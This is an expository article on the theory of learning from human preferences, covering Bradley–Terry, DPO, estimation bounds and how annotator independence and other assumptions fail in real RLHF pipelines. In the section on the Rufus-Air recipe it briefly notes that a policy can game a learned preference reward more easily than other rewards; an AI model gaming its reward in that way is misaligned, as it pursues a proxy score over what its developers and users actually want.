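# Assumptions of RLHF learning theory that fail in language-model practice

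## What the theory of learning from human preferences assumes and promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of which output they prefer. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Around 2019 they turned to language models, and the method became famous with ChatGPT, whose success it made possible, as Lambert (2026) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method is useful because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two model-written answers to a difficult question than to write an ideal answer themselves.

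The theory of learning from human preferences shows that if annotators choose according to a certain formula, the model can represent what they want, and other conditions hold, then the procedure recovers their preferences with an error that shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Developers of language models routinely break most of these conditions, yet the models they train are useful. The conditions may matter less than the proofs suggest, or breaking them may cause problems that ordinary tests miss. Determining which is true requires knowing what the theory assumes and at which step.

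### From comparisons to a policy

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Theorists call this distribution the policy. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model RLHF starts from, usually one that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people.

In the first stage the developer draws two responses to the same prompt and asks an annotator which is better. The theory supposes a hidden score behind the choice, the true reward $r^*(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two such scores into a chance of preferring the first response:

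$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal reward, annotators prefer each half the time. They prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change them. Comparisons can therefore identify differences in reward but not its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

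The developer then fits a reward model $r$, a network that gives a prompt and response a single score, by maximum likelihood: the fitted parameters are those under which the observed choices are most probable. In practice that means minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to the loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds 2.13.

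The second stage trains the policy to earn a high score without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the new policy always gives one response, and the reference policy gave that response one time in eight, the divergence is $\log 8$, about 2.1. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on a limited range of responses, and there is no reason to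 trust its scores outside that range. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

Sampling a word is a discrete step, so developers cannot maximize this objective by simply differentiating it. They instead use reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update.

### The exact solution, and a way around the reward model

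On paper the second stage has an exact answer. Take one prompt and some algebra, and the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

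The reweighting is steep when $\beta$ is small. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Errors in the reward are exponentiated in the same way, so an error of 0.2 in a reward gap changes the odds by a factor of about 7 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it sums over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that for learning from comparisons nobody needs to. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

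$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, and the chance of a preference now depends on policies alone. Maximum likelihood then yields a loss for the policy itself. Write $s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the amount by which the trained policy has raised or lowered a response's log-probability, times $\beta$. The loss for one comparison is

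$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model, no sampling during training and no reinforcement learning. The quantity $s(y)$, called the implicit reward, takes the place of the reward model.

The derivation is so short that its premises are easy to miss. The cancellation depends on the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to rankings. The step to $\pi = \pi^*$ is valid for what Rafailov and colleagues call a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the policy can be any distribution, but a neural network of a given size can represent only some distributions. The claim that DPO and the two-stage pipeline reach the same policy is about the end points of training, which a real run may never reach.

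### How much the data pin down

The derivations so far take the reward as given. How accurate will a fitted reward be? Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, gave the answer that much later work starts from. They assume that the true reward is linear:

$$r^*(x,y) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle$$

The feature map $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers. In a language model these would be the activations left when one removes the last layer. The vector $\theta^*$ holds one unknown weight per feature. With $\phi$ fixed, fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, a problem that statisticians have understood for decades. The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

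$$\big\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\big\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

On the right, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\delta$ is the chance one accepts that the bound fails, and $C$ is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. On the left is the error in the weights, measured in a norm that depends on the data. Its matrix averages over the comparisons:

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^{\top}, \qquad z_i = \phi(x_i, y_{i,1}) - \phi(x_i, y_{i,0})$$

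where $y_{i,1}$ and $y_{i,0}$ are the two responses in comparison $i$. Written out, the squared norm is the average of $\langle \hat\theta - \theta^*, z_i\rangle^2$. So the left side has a plain meaning: it is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted reward gap, over the pairs that annotators actually compared.

Liu and colleagues give $d$ as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. With 100,000 comparisons, the square root is about 0.20, ignoring the $\delta$ term, which adds only 3 to the 4,096 at $\delta = 0.05$. If $C$ were 1, the typical error in a reward gap would be at most 0.20, enough to change a 50% preference probability to 55%. Reducing the root to 0.05 would take about 1.6 million comparisons, because the root shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

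But $C$ is probably not 1. In the full version of the lemma, the root is also multiplied by a factor $1/\gamma$, which depends on how widely rewards can range. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, the factor is about 5, which raises the bound from 0.20 to about 1. When they lie between −5 and 5, the factor is about 150 and the bound is about 30, three times the largest gap that such rewards allow. The factor grows with the range because annotators almost always choose a response that is far better than the other, and a near-unanimous vote gives little information about the exact size of the gap. At realistic sizes, then, the result is best read as a description of how the error changes with $d$ and $n$, and it offers hardly any guarantee about a particular reward model.

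The bound also applies only to the compared pairs. If no two compared responses differed along some direction in feature space, that direction contributes nothing to the norm, so the weights there can be badly wrong without raising the left side of the bound. A small estimation error therefore does not by itself yield a good policy, and Zhu and colleagues prove that simply following the fitted reward can fail.

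### The seven assumptions and where they enter

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, identify two approximations in RLHF. The first converts pairwise choices into a score for each response, and the second assumes that a reward model fitted to finite data will score new responses correctly. Each combines several premises, seven in all, that fail for different reasons and have different remedies.

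| Assumption | What it requires | Step that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent annotators | Each label is an independent draw from one population with one set of preferences | The likelihood multiplies the chances of separate labels, and the error shrinks with $n$ |
| Bradley–Terry formula | The chance of a preference is the logistic function of the reward gap | The loss for the reward model; the cancellation of $Z(x)$ in DPO |
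| Realizable model classes | Some setting of the reward model equals the true reward; some policy in the class equals $\pi^*$ | The existence of $\theta^*$; the closed form behind DPO |
| Fixed features | $\phi$ stays the same while the reward model learns | The reduction to logistic regression; a matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ that depends on the data alone |
| Known coverage | The data represent, to a degree one can state, the responses of the policy of interest | The step from accurate rewards on compared pairs to a good policy |
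| Single-round data | Collection of comparisons ends before fitting begins | The treatment of the $n$ pairs as given in advance |
| Exact optimization | Training finds the true optimum of each objective | The definitions of $\hat\theta$ and $\pi^*$ |

The theorems use these assumptions differently. The estimation bound requires all of them except coverage, which it avoids by measuring error only where there are data. The DPO derivation does not use features, but it relies more heavily on realizability because the policy network must be able to express the ideal policy exactly.

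The theorists acknowledge most of these assumptions. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI's reward models also adjust the features $\phi$ during training, and that they hold $\phi$ fixed "for simplicity of theoretical analysis". They leave several gaps for later work, including slowly changing features, other models of human choice, and the fine-tuning of a policy by reinforcement learning, which they replace with a policy that picks the top-scoring response.

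### Two pipelines on record

Zhu and colleagues used InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, as their example of RLHF for language models. It is now outdated, but OpenAI documented it unusually well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. They saw four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs.

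Pairs from the same prompt are far from independent. Ouyang and colleagues call them "very correlated" and report that when they shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. Contractors who judged the same material agreed about 73% of the time.

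The reward model had 6 billion parameters. PPO then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word). Plain PPO had made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so the released recipe added a third term to the objective that rewarded predicting ordinary pretraining text well. The exact solution given earlier does not solve this modified objective. Data collection was also not strictly a single round, because the team could gather fresh comparisons on the current best policy and repeat both stages. In practice, most comparisons came from the supervised models and some from policies already trained with PPO.

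For comparison, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open base model of 106 billion parameters in eight stages, ending with RLHF. The team collected no new labels. It used an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, but did not train on that dataset's preference labels. The policy answered the prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with others the policy gave to the same prompt, adjusted the policy. A length penalty lowered positive scores for overlong answers.

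This worked by the measure the team chose, Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to open-ended prompts. The win rate rose from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. The choice of prompts mattered a lot. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged coding and instruction following. The reward model could not reliably score prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, so reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning got worse. Chang and colleagues remark that Bradley–Terry scores are unbounded and noisy, and that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

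The theory fits such a pipeline awkwardly. The pipeline's first stage took place earlier and elsewhere, with other people choosing the annotators and data. None of the comparisons used to train the Skywork model can have concerned answers by Rufus-Air, which did not yet exist. The scores also span a wide range. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses ran from 4.2 to 6.7 points across the three datasets that the team examined. If true rewards had gaps that size, the factor $1/\gamma$ in the bound would be about 30 for the largest of these averages, and quite possibly more, since an average gap understates the extremes.

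### What the theory is no longer about

In 2022, preference learning made up most of a language model's training after its first round of supervised fine-tuning. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of reinforcement learning by how outputs are judged, with a learned model in preference tuning and a program in training with verifiable rewards. The program is either a unit test for code or a check that an answer matches the known solution.

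Rufus-Air uses verifiable rewards in its reasoning and coding stages and in two of its three stages for agents, which are models that act through tools. A language model with a rubric grades instruction following. Only the final stage uses a reward model fitted to preferences. The team put it last because a policy can game that reward more easily than any other in the recipe.

The seven assumptions do not apply to a unit test, which involves no annotators, Bradley–Terry formula or fitted reward. Checkable rewards have other problems. That leaves preference theory with the behaviour that no program can check, namely whether an answer is helpful, clear, considerate or harmful in a way that only a reader would notice. This behaviour accounts for a smaller share of training than it once did, but mistaken rewards are hardest to catch there.

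### What follows when an assumption is false

A theorem of this kind gives an upper bound on the error if certain premises hold. When a premise fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that bound. The bound may still hold for some other reason, perhaps one that nobody has proved yet, or it may hold approximately, or it may fail badly.

InstructGPT violated three of the theory's assumptions. Its reward model did not have fixed features, its comparisons were not independent, and its 40 contractors, who disagreed on a quarter of the cases, did not share one set of preferences. Yet labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This result does not show that the violations were harmless, because it measures improvement over the starting point, while the theory is about the distance between the trained policy and the best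 possible one. A policy can improve greatly on its starting point and still fall far short of what the same labels could have produced.

Showing that practice violates an assumption is usually easy, but it is not enough. Each of the seven assumptions raises three questions. Is it false in real pipelines, and by how much? Does the theorem's conclusion still hold, perhaps in a weaker form or under a weaker premise that has been proved sufficient? How large a loss have experiments measured when the assumption fails? The answers can differ, since a plainly false assumption may cause almost no loss while one that is only slightly wrong causes most of it.

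## Labels as independent draws from one population of annotators

The reward model's likelihood assumes that, for every prompt and pair of responses, some fixed share of a population prefers the first response, and that each label is the answer of one person drawn at random from that population. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption in full. In practice, a few dozen contractors may each label thousands of pairs, and some tire as they work.

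The word "independent" runs three claims together:

- The error in one label does not help to predict the error in another.
- All labels follow the same distribution.
- Each label reports a preference that the annotator really holds and would report again next week.

A pipeline can violate any one of these assumptions without violating the others, and the effects differ. Correlated errors make estimates less precise, while a shifted distribution changes what the reward model learns. A label that doesn't reflect a preference may give the model nothing to learn.

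### Many labels from few people

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered answers. Suppose each annotator gives $m$ labels, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two labels from the same annotator have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the $m$ labels then contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,\big]$$

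The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

A hypothetical dataset has 100,000 labels from 40 people, 2,500 each, with $\rho = 0.02$. A spot check would probably miss a correlation that small, but the design effect is $1 + 2{,}499 \times 0.02$, or about 51, so the 100,000 labels are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. In the estimation bound for a model with 4,096 features, the square root would rise from 0.20 to about 1.4. More labels from the same people would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed $40/0.02 = 2{,}000$. Spreading the same 100,000 labels over 400 people would raise the effective number to about 16,700.

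Studies of ratings show losses of this kind. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), which examines a multilingual benchmark for emotional text, annotator identity accounts for 29% of the variance among the random factors and item difficulty for 7%. With only three annotators, the ranking of systems cannot reach the usual reliability threshold, however many sentences are rated. With 290 sentences, 27 annotators are enough to reach it. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalyses POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings, and accounts for each annotator's general leaning. This raises the standard error of the average rating from 0.05 to 0.18, which is equivalent to losing more than nine tenths of the data. An apparent difference between Black raters and the reference group, highly significant in the original analysis ($p = 0.00004$), is no longer significant ($p = 0.24$).

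### What cancels in a comparison

RLHF labels are mostly comparisons, for which the design effect formula can badly overstate the loss. An annotator's general generosity distorts an average rating but cancels in a comparison, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person's scores for two unrelated models' answers to the same prompt correlate at 0.14 because they share a person and a prompt. That correlation gives a rough idea of the size of the shared bias, but a design effect computed from it would count this bias even though comparisons remove it.

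An annotator's taste does not cancel out of a comparison if it bears on the difference between the two responses. Someone who likes long answers will favour the longer response in pair after pair. This person's labels look uncorrelated if they are coded as left or right and the order is random, but strongly correlated if they are coded as longer or shorter. A preference dataset therefore has no single within-annotator correlation $\rho$. The design effect is close to 1 for features that all annotators value equally and large for features they value differently.

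Suppose the weight people put on length varies across the population with a standard deviation of 0.5. A reward model fitted to 40 people's choices will then have an error of roughly $0.5/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.08, in that weight, even with unlimited labels, because it converges on the average taste of those 40 people. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form, where the relevant $n$ for a feature people disagree about is closer to the number of people than to the number of labels.

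Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, state that nobody has directly measured how large these correlations are in real RLHF labelling, and no measurement seems to have appeared since their September revision. Their example uses a different kind of cluster, made up of workers who share a vendor, a region and working conditions. If 1,000 workers in clusters of 200 give one label each, and the correlation is 0.1, the effective number of labels is 48. That correlation is also an assumption, but the example shows that hiring more people helps less if they all work under the same conditions.

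The nearest thing to a measurement of this correlation comes from a study of short stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one story by a reasoning model and one by a model without that training. The statistical model included a term for each reader's general leaning towards or away from the reasoning models. The variance of that leaning had a median of 0.38 on the logistic scale, against 0.28 for differences between pairs of stories. This implies a correlation of about 0.1 between two choices by the same reader, which is harmful because a leaning towards one model's style doesn't cancel out when the reader compares two stories. At that value, 40 annotators could never supply more than 400 effective labels about that style, however many comparisons they made.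 Seven readers are too few for a precise estimate, and fiction invites more disagreement than most prompts, but the result gives no reason to think that the guess of 0.02 was too high.

### Pairs cut from one ranking

InstructGPT's comparison labels depend on one another because OpenAI derived them from rankings. If a contractor ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, whose labels could carry up to 36 bits of information if they were independent. But there are only 362,880 ways to rank nine responses, so the labels together carry at most 18.5 bits.

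Zhu and colleagues analysed this practice under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The annotator chooses a response as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then chooses from the rest in the same way until all are ranked. Maximum likelihood on the full ranking multiplies the probabilities of these choices. OpenAI's method multiplies the Bradley–Terry probabilities for all the pairs, as if a different person had judged each pair.

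Both estimators converge on the true reward. The split estimator wrongly treats pairs from the same ranking as independent, but it still converges because it models each individual pair correctly. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that one given response ranks above another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. With many rankings, however, the split estimator has the larger variance.

The $n$ in the bound also counts rankings, not pairs. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses the contractors ranked per prompt. Using the number of pairs as $n$ would make the square root up to six times too small. A ranking of nine holds more information than a single comparison, so the true precision lies between what the two counts would give. This seems the least worrying way in which practice breaks independence, since developers can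 fit the full ranking instead of separate pairs.

### AI judges that share their mistakes

Many pipelines now replace some or all of their human annotators with language models. Rufus-Air's final stage effectively had a single annotator, because one reward model scored every answer. Querying one model repeatedly, or querying several models, looks like a cheap way to get independent labels.

Some of a judge's error is random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times. About 45% of the variance in the scores came from the judge's own inconsistency. Averaging removes that part, but the resulting score may still be wrong. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models check ten times whether each answer agreed with a reference solution. On the balanced half of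 their benchmark, repeated verdicts on an item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. By the design-effect formula, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would carry no more than two. The models were verifying answers, and repeated preference judgments might be more or less correlated.

Using different models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) points out that judges share training data, architectures and prompts. It constructs a case in which every judge is right more often than not, but the judges sometimes agree on the wrong answer. A voting rule that assumes independence treats this agreement as decisive evidence, so it misclassifies a constant share of items however many judges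 vote, while a rule that accounts for the dependence makes almost no errors. The construction uses a model of magnetism and is not meant to describe real judges, but it proves that adding judges does not always correct for shared mistakes.

In the story study, an ensemble of AI judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers gave those stories 55% of their votes. All five configurations of the judge leaned the same way. For one pair of models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the readers leaned towards V3, but the judges chose R1 95% of the time. The researchers had already checked the ensemble against human ratings of older stories and found a respectable correlation of 0.64. A reward model trained on such labels would learn the judges' bias precisely, and their high agreement would make the data look clean.

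### Disagreement, carelessness and shifts in the population

The claim that all labels follow one distribution is harder to test, because disagreement alone does not refute it. If every pair had a right answer and each contractor found it independently with the same probability, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would mean that 84% of labels were right. But contractors who made no errors would also agree 73% of the time if the population split 84 to 16 on every pair, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.65 under Bradley–Terry. A developer who attributes the disagreement to error should look for better annotators, while one who attributes it to differing preferences does not need to change anything, because Bradley–Terry already allows for split votes.

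Agreement also depends on how close the responses are in quality. The seven story readers agreed on their overall preference in only 52% of cases, against 50% for coin flips. All seven did agree on a few pairs with a clear difference in quality. Ratings were also much more reliable in an earlier study that applied the same criteria to a wider range of stories, many by weaker models. As models improve and developers compare two good answers from the same model, low agreement may become normal even among conscientious annotators.

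Liu, Wang and colleagues model carelessness directly. With probability $q$ the annotator reads the pair properly and answers as the theory supposes, and otherwise the annotator flips a coin:

$$P(\text{label favours } y_1) = q\,P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

Coin flips are wrong half the time, so $q = 0.6$ means that 20% of labels point the opposite way from a careful answer. The order of any two responses stays the same, but the fitted gaps shrink: a true gap of 1 becomes 0.57 and a true gap of 2 becomes 0.99. No gap can exceed 1.39, however strong the true preference. In the second stage of RLHF, halving all rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the policy moves less than it should. The shrunken gaps also no longer add up (0.57 twice is 1.14, not 0.99), so the Bradley–Terry formula fails too. For closely matched responses, the developer needs about $1/q^2 \approx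 2.8$ times as many labels to reach the same precision.

Liu, Wang and colleagues cite work that puts noise above 20% in many preference datasets, and other studies in which noisy or flipped labels made alignment significantly worse. The coin-flip model explains some of that harm as lost information. But it ignores a network's capacity to memorize wrong labels, and it assumes that annotators are equally careless on all pairs. If they flip coins mainly on long technical answers, the compression occurs mainly on those answers and distorts the reward unevenly.

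Annotators may also differ in how careless they are. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, consider a version in which each person's effort multiplies the reward gap by a factor between 0 and 1, so labels from two people follow different distributions even if both have the same tastes. In experiments on the recruitment platform Prolific, they found that test questions with near-certain answers, made to look like ordinary ones, revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks. (Lasting differences in taste cause a further problem, because an average over people who each follow the Bradley–Terry formula does not itself follow it.)

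Noise of this sort has no consistent direction, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about a shift that does. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of labels come from people under strain, and that strain raises their chance of choosing the more soothing answer by 15 percentage points. Across the dataset, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap moves by 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy then multiplies the odds of the soothing answer by more than three. Even if the labels are independent, collecting more from the same workforce doesn't remove the shift and only measures the shifted preference more exactly. They have evidence of strain among content moderators, whose work is similar, but none that it has altered preference labels.

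### Whether a label reports a preference at all

Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers change from one interview to the next. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same happens in RLHF. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

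Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical responses, and people may reasonably score different responses differently. The clearest evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same, yet the ratings differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, the annotator could have applied different standards on different occasions. Since they examined only inconsistent cases, the set does not show how common such behaviour is.

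PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words. About 17% of these ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one prompt asking for help defeating a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators as a group rated one reactor prompt 15 points below the other, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

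To test whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm. They measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a group, relative to random groups of that person's own ratings, and split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by roughly half that gap, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

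They then simulated panels by drawing five annotators at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they count 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Any half of the annotators would produce some flips, particularly on prompts near the threshold, and the simulation did not include a randomly chosen half for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of annotators changes the labels, but it is weaker evidence that inconsistency is the reason.

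Filtering out inconsistent annotators may not improve the labels. Prompts within one type of harm differ in severity, so an annotator who separates mild cases from grave ones will vary more than one who rates them all near 100, and may be penalized for it. Filtering would also mostly affect permissive annotators, since inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65, and a permissive view can be a sincere minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that filtering may discard valid signal and that some odd patterns may reflect values they do not understand. Age, ethnicity, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter would probably not exclude one demographic group, but minority opinions need not follow demographic lines. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the removal of annotators with too many unexpected answers among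 the choices that every pipeline must make, and finds that technical reports often leave the reasons for such choices unstated.

These results also may not carry over to reward modelling because the annotators gave scores on a scale. A person whose scores drift between sessions may still choose the same response each time in a direct comparison. Nobody has yet tested whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. Most preference datasets cannot be used to test it because annotators rarely see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. If developers also recorded who gave each label, they could use the same data to estimate the correlations needed to calculate the design effect.

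## Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula

Annotators can be independent, careful and consistent and still make choices that no reward model can reproduce. The Bradley–Terry formula constrains how people's choices on one pair of responses relate to their choices on other pairs, and this constraint is much stricter than the one a shared ranking would impose.

### What the formula adds to a ranking

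Under the formula, each response has one score, whatever it is compared with. Preferences must therefore be transitive: if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), an October tutorial that still builds on Bradley–Terry, derives the formula from an assumption about noise. The annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of each choice is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability.

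Rearranging the formula shows how much it pins down:

$$\log \frac{P(y \succ y' \mid x)}{1 - P(y \succ y' \mid x)} = r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')$$

The Bradley–Terry formula sets the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference between two scores, so log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the formula implies that they prefer A to C by 4 to 1. If they instead preferred A to C by 9 to 1, their ranking would still be clear, but their preferences would violate the formula.

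Normally distributed errors would give a slightly different curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The two curves nearly match for moderate preferences. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the logistic curve implies that 88% prefer A to C, and Thurstone's implies 89%. The curves differ more when people nearly all agree. If both percentages are 95%, the logistic curve implies that about one person in 360 prefers C to A, compared with about one in 2,000 under Thurstone's.

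A mixed population's combined preferences can violate the formula even if each member's preferences follow it. Suppose half the annotators see a reward gap of 4 between A and B and none between B and C, while the other half see no gap between A and B and a gap of 4 between B and C. Across the population, 74% prefer A to B, 74% prefer B to C, and 98% prefer A to C. Under the formula, the first two percentages would imply 89% for the third, so no single set of scores gives all three, even though the population clearly ranks A above B and B above C.

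### When one score per response fits the data

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset and ask when any score could explain it. Let $f(y,y'\mid x)$ be the share of records for prompt $x$ in which $y$ won and $y'$ lost. They prove that a Bradley–Terry score exists exactly when some positive function $h$ satisfies

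$$f(y,y'\mid x)\,\big/\,f(y',y\mid x) \;=\; h(x,y)\,\big/\,h(x,y')$$

for every pair that occurs in the data. The score is then $r = \log h$.

Preference data follows the Bradley–Terry formula if winners are drawn from a distribution $p_+(y\mid x)$ and losers are drawn independently from a separate distribution $p_-(y\mid x)$. The formula then fits exactly, with the score $r = \log(p_+/p_-)$. A developer creates such data by taking preferred answers from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model. In that case, the score only measures how much likelier the strong model was than the weak one to write a given answer, and doesn't reflect people's opinions of it.

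Pukdee and colleagues also show a weaker converse, that any preferences that fit the formula could have come from some independent process, though the actual process may differ. In ordinary RLHF, one model writes both responses and an annotator picks the better one. Winners and losers are then dependent even if the annotator follows Bradley–Terry perfectly, because a mediocre response tends to win only when its opponent is worse. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for instance when someone makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. It can't be more than a warning sign, because ordinary RLHF data would also trigger it.

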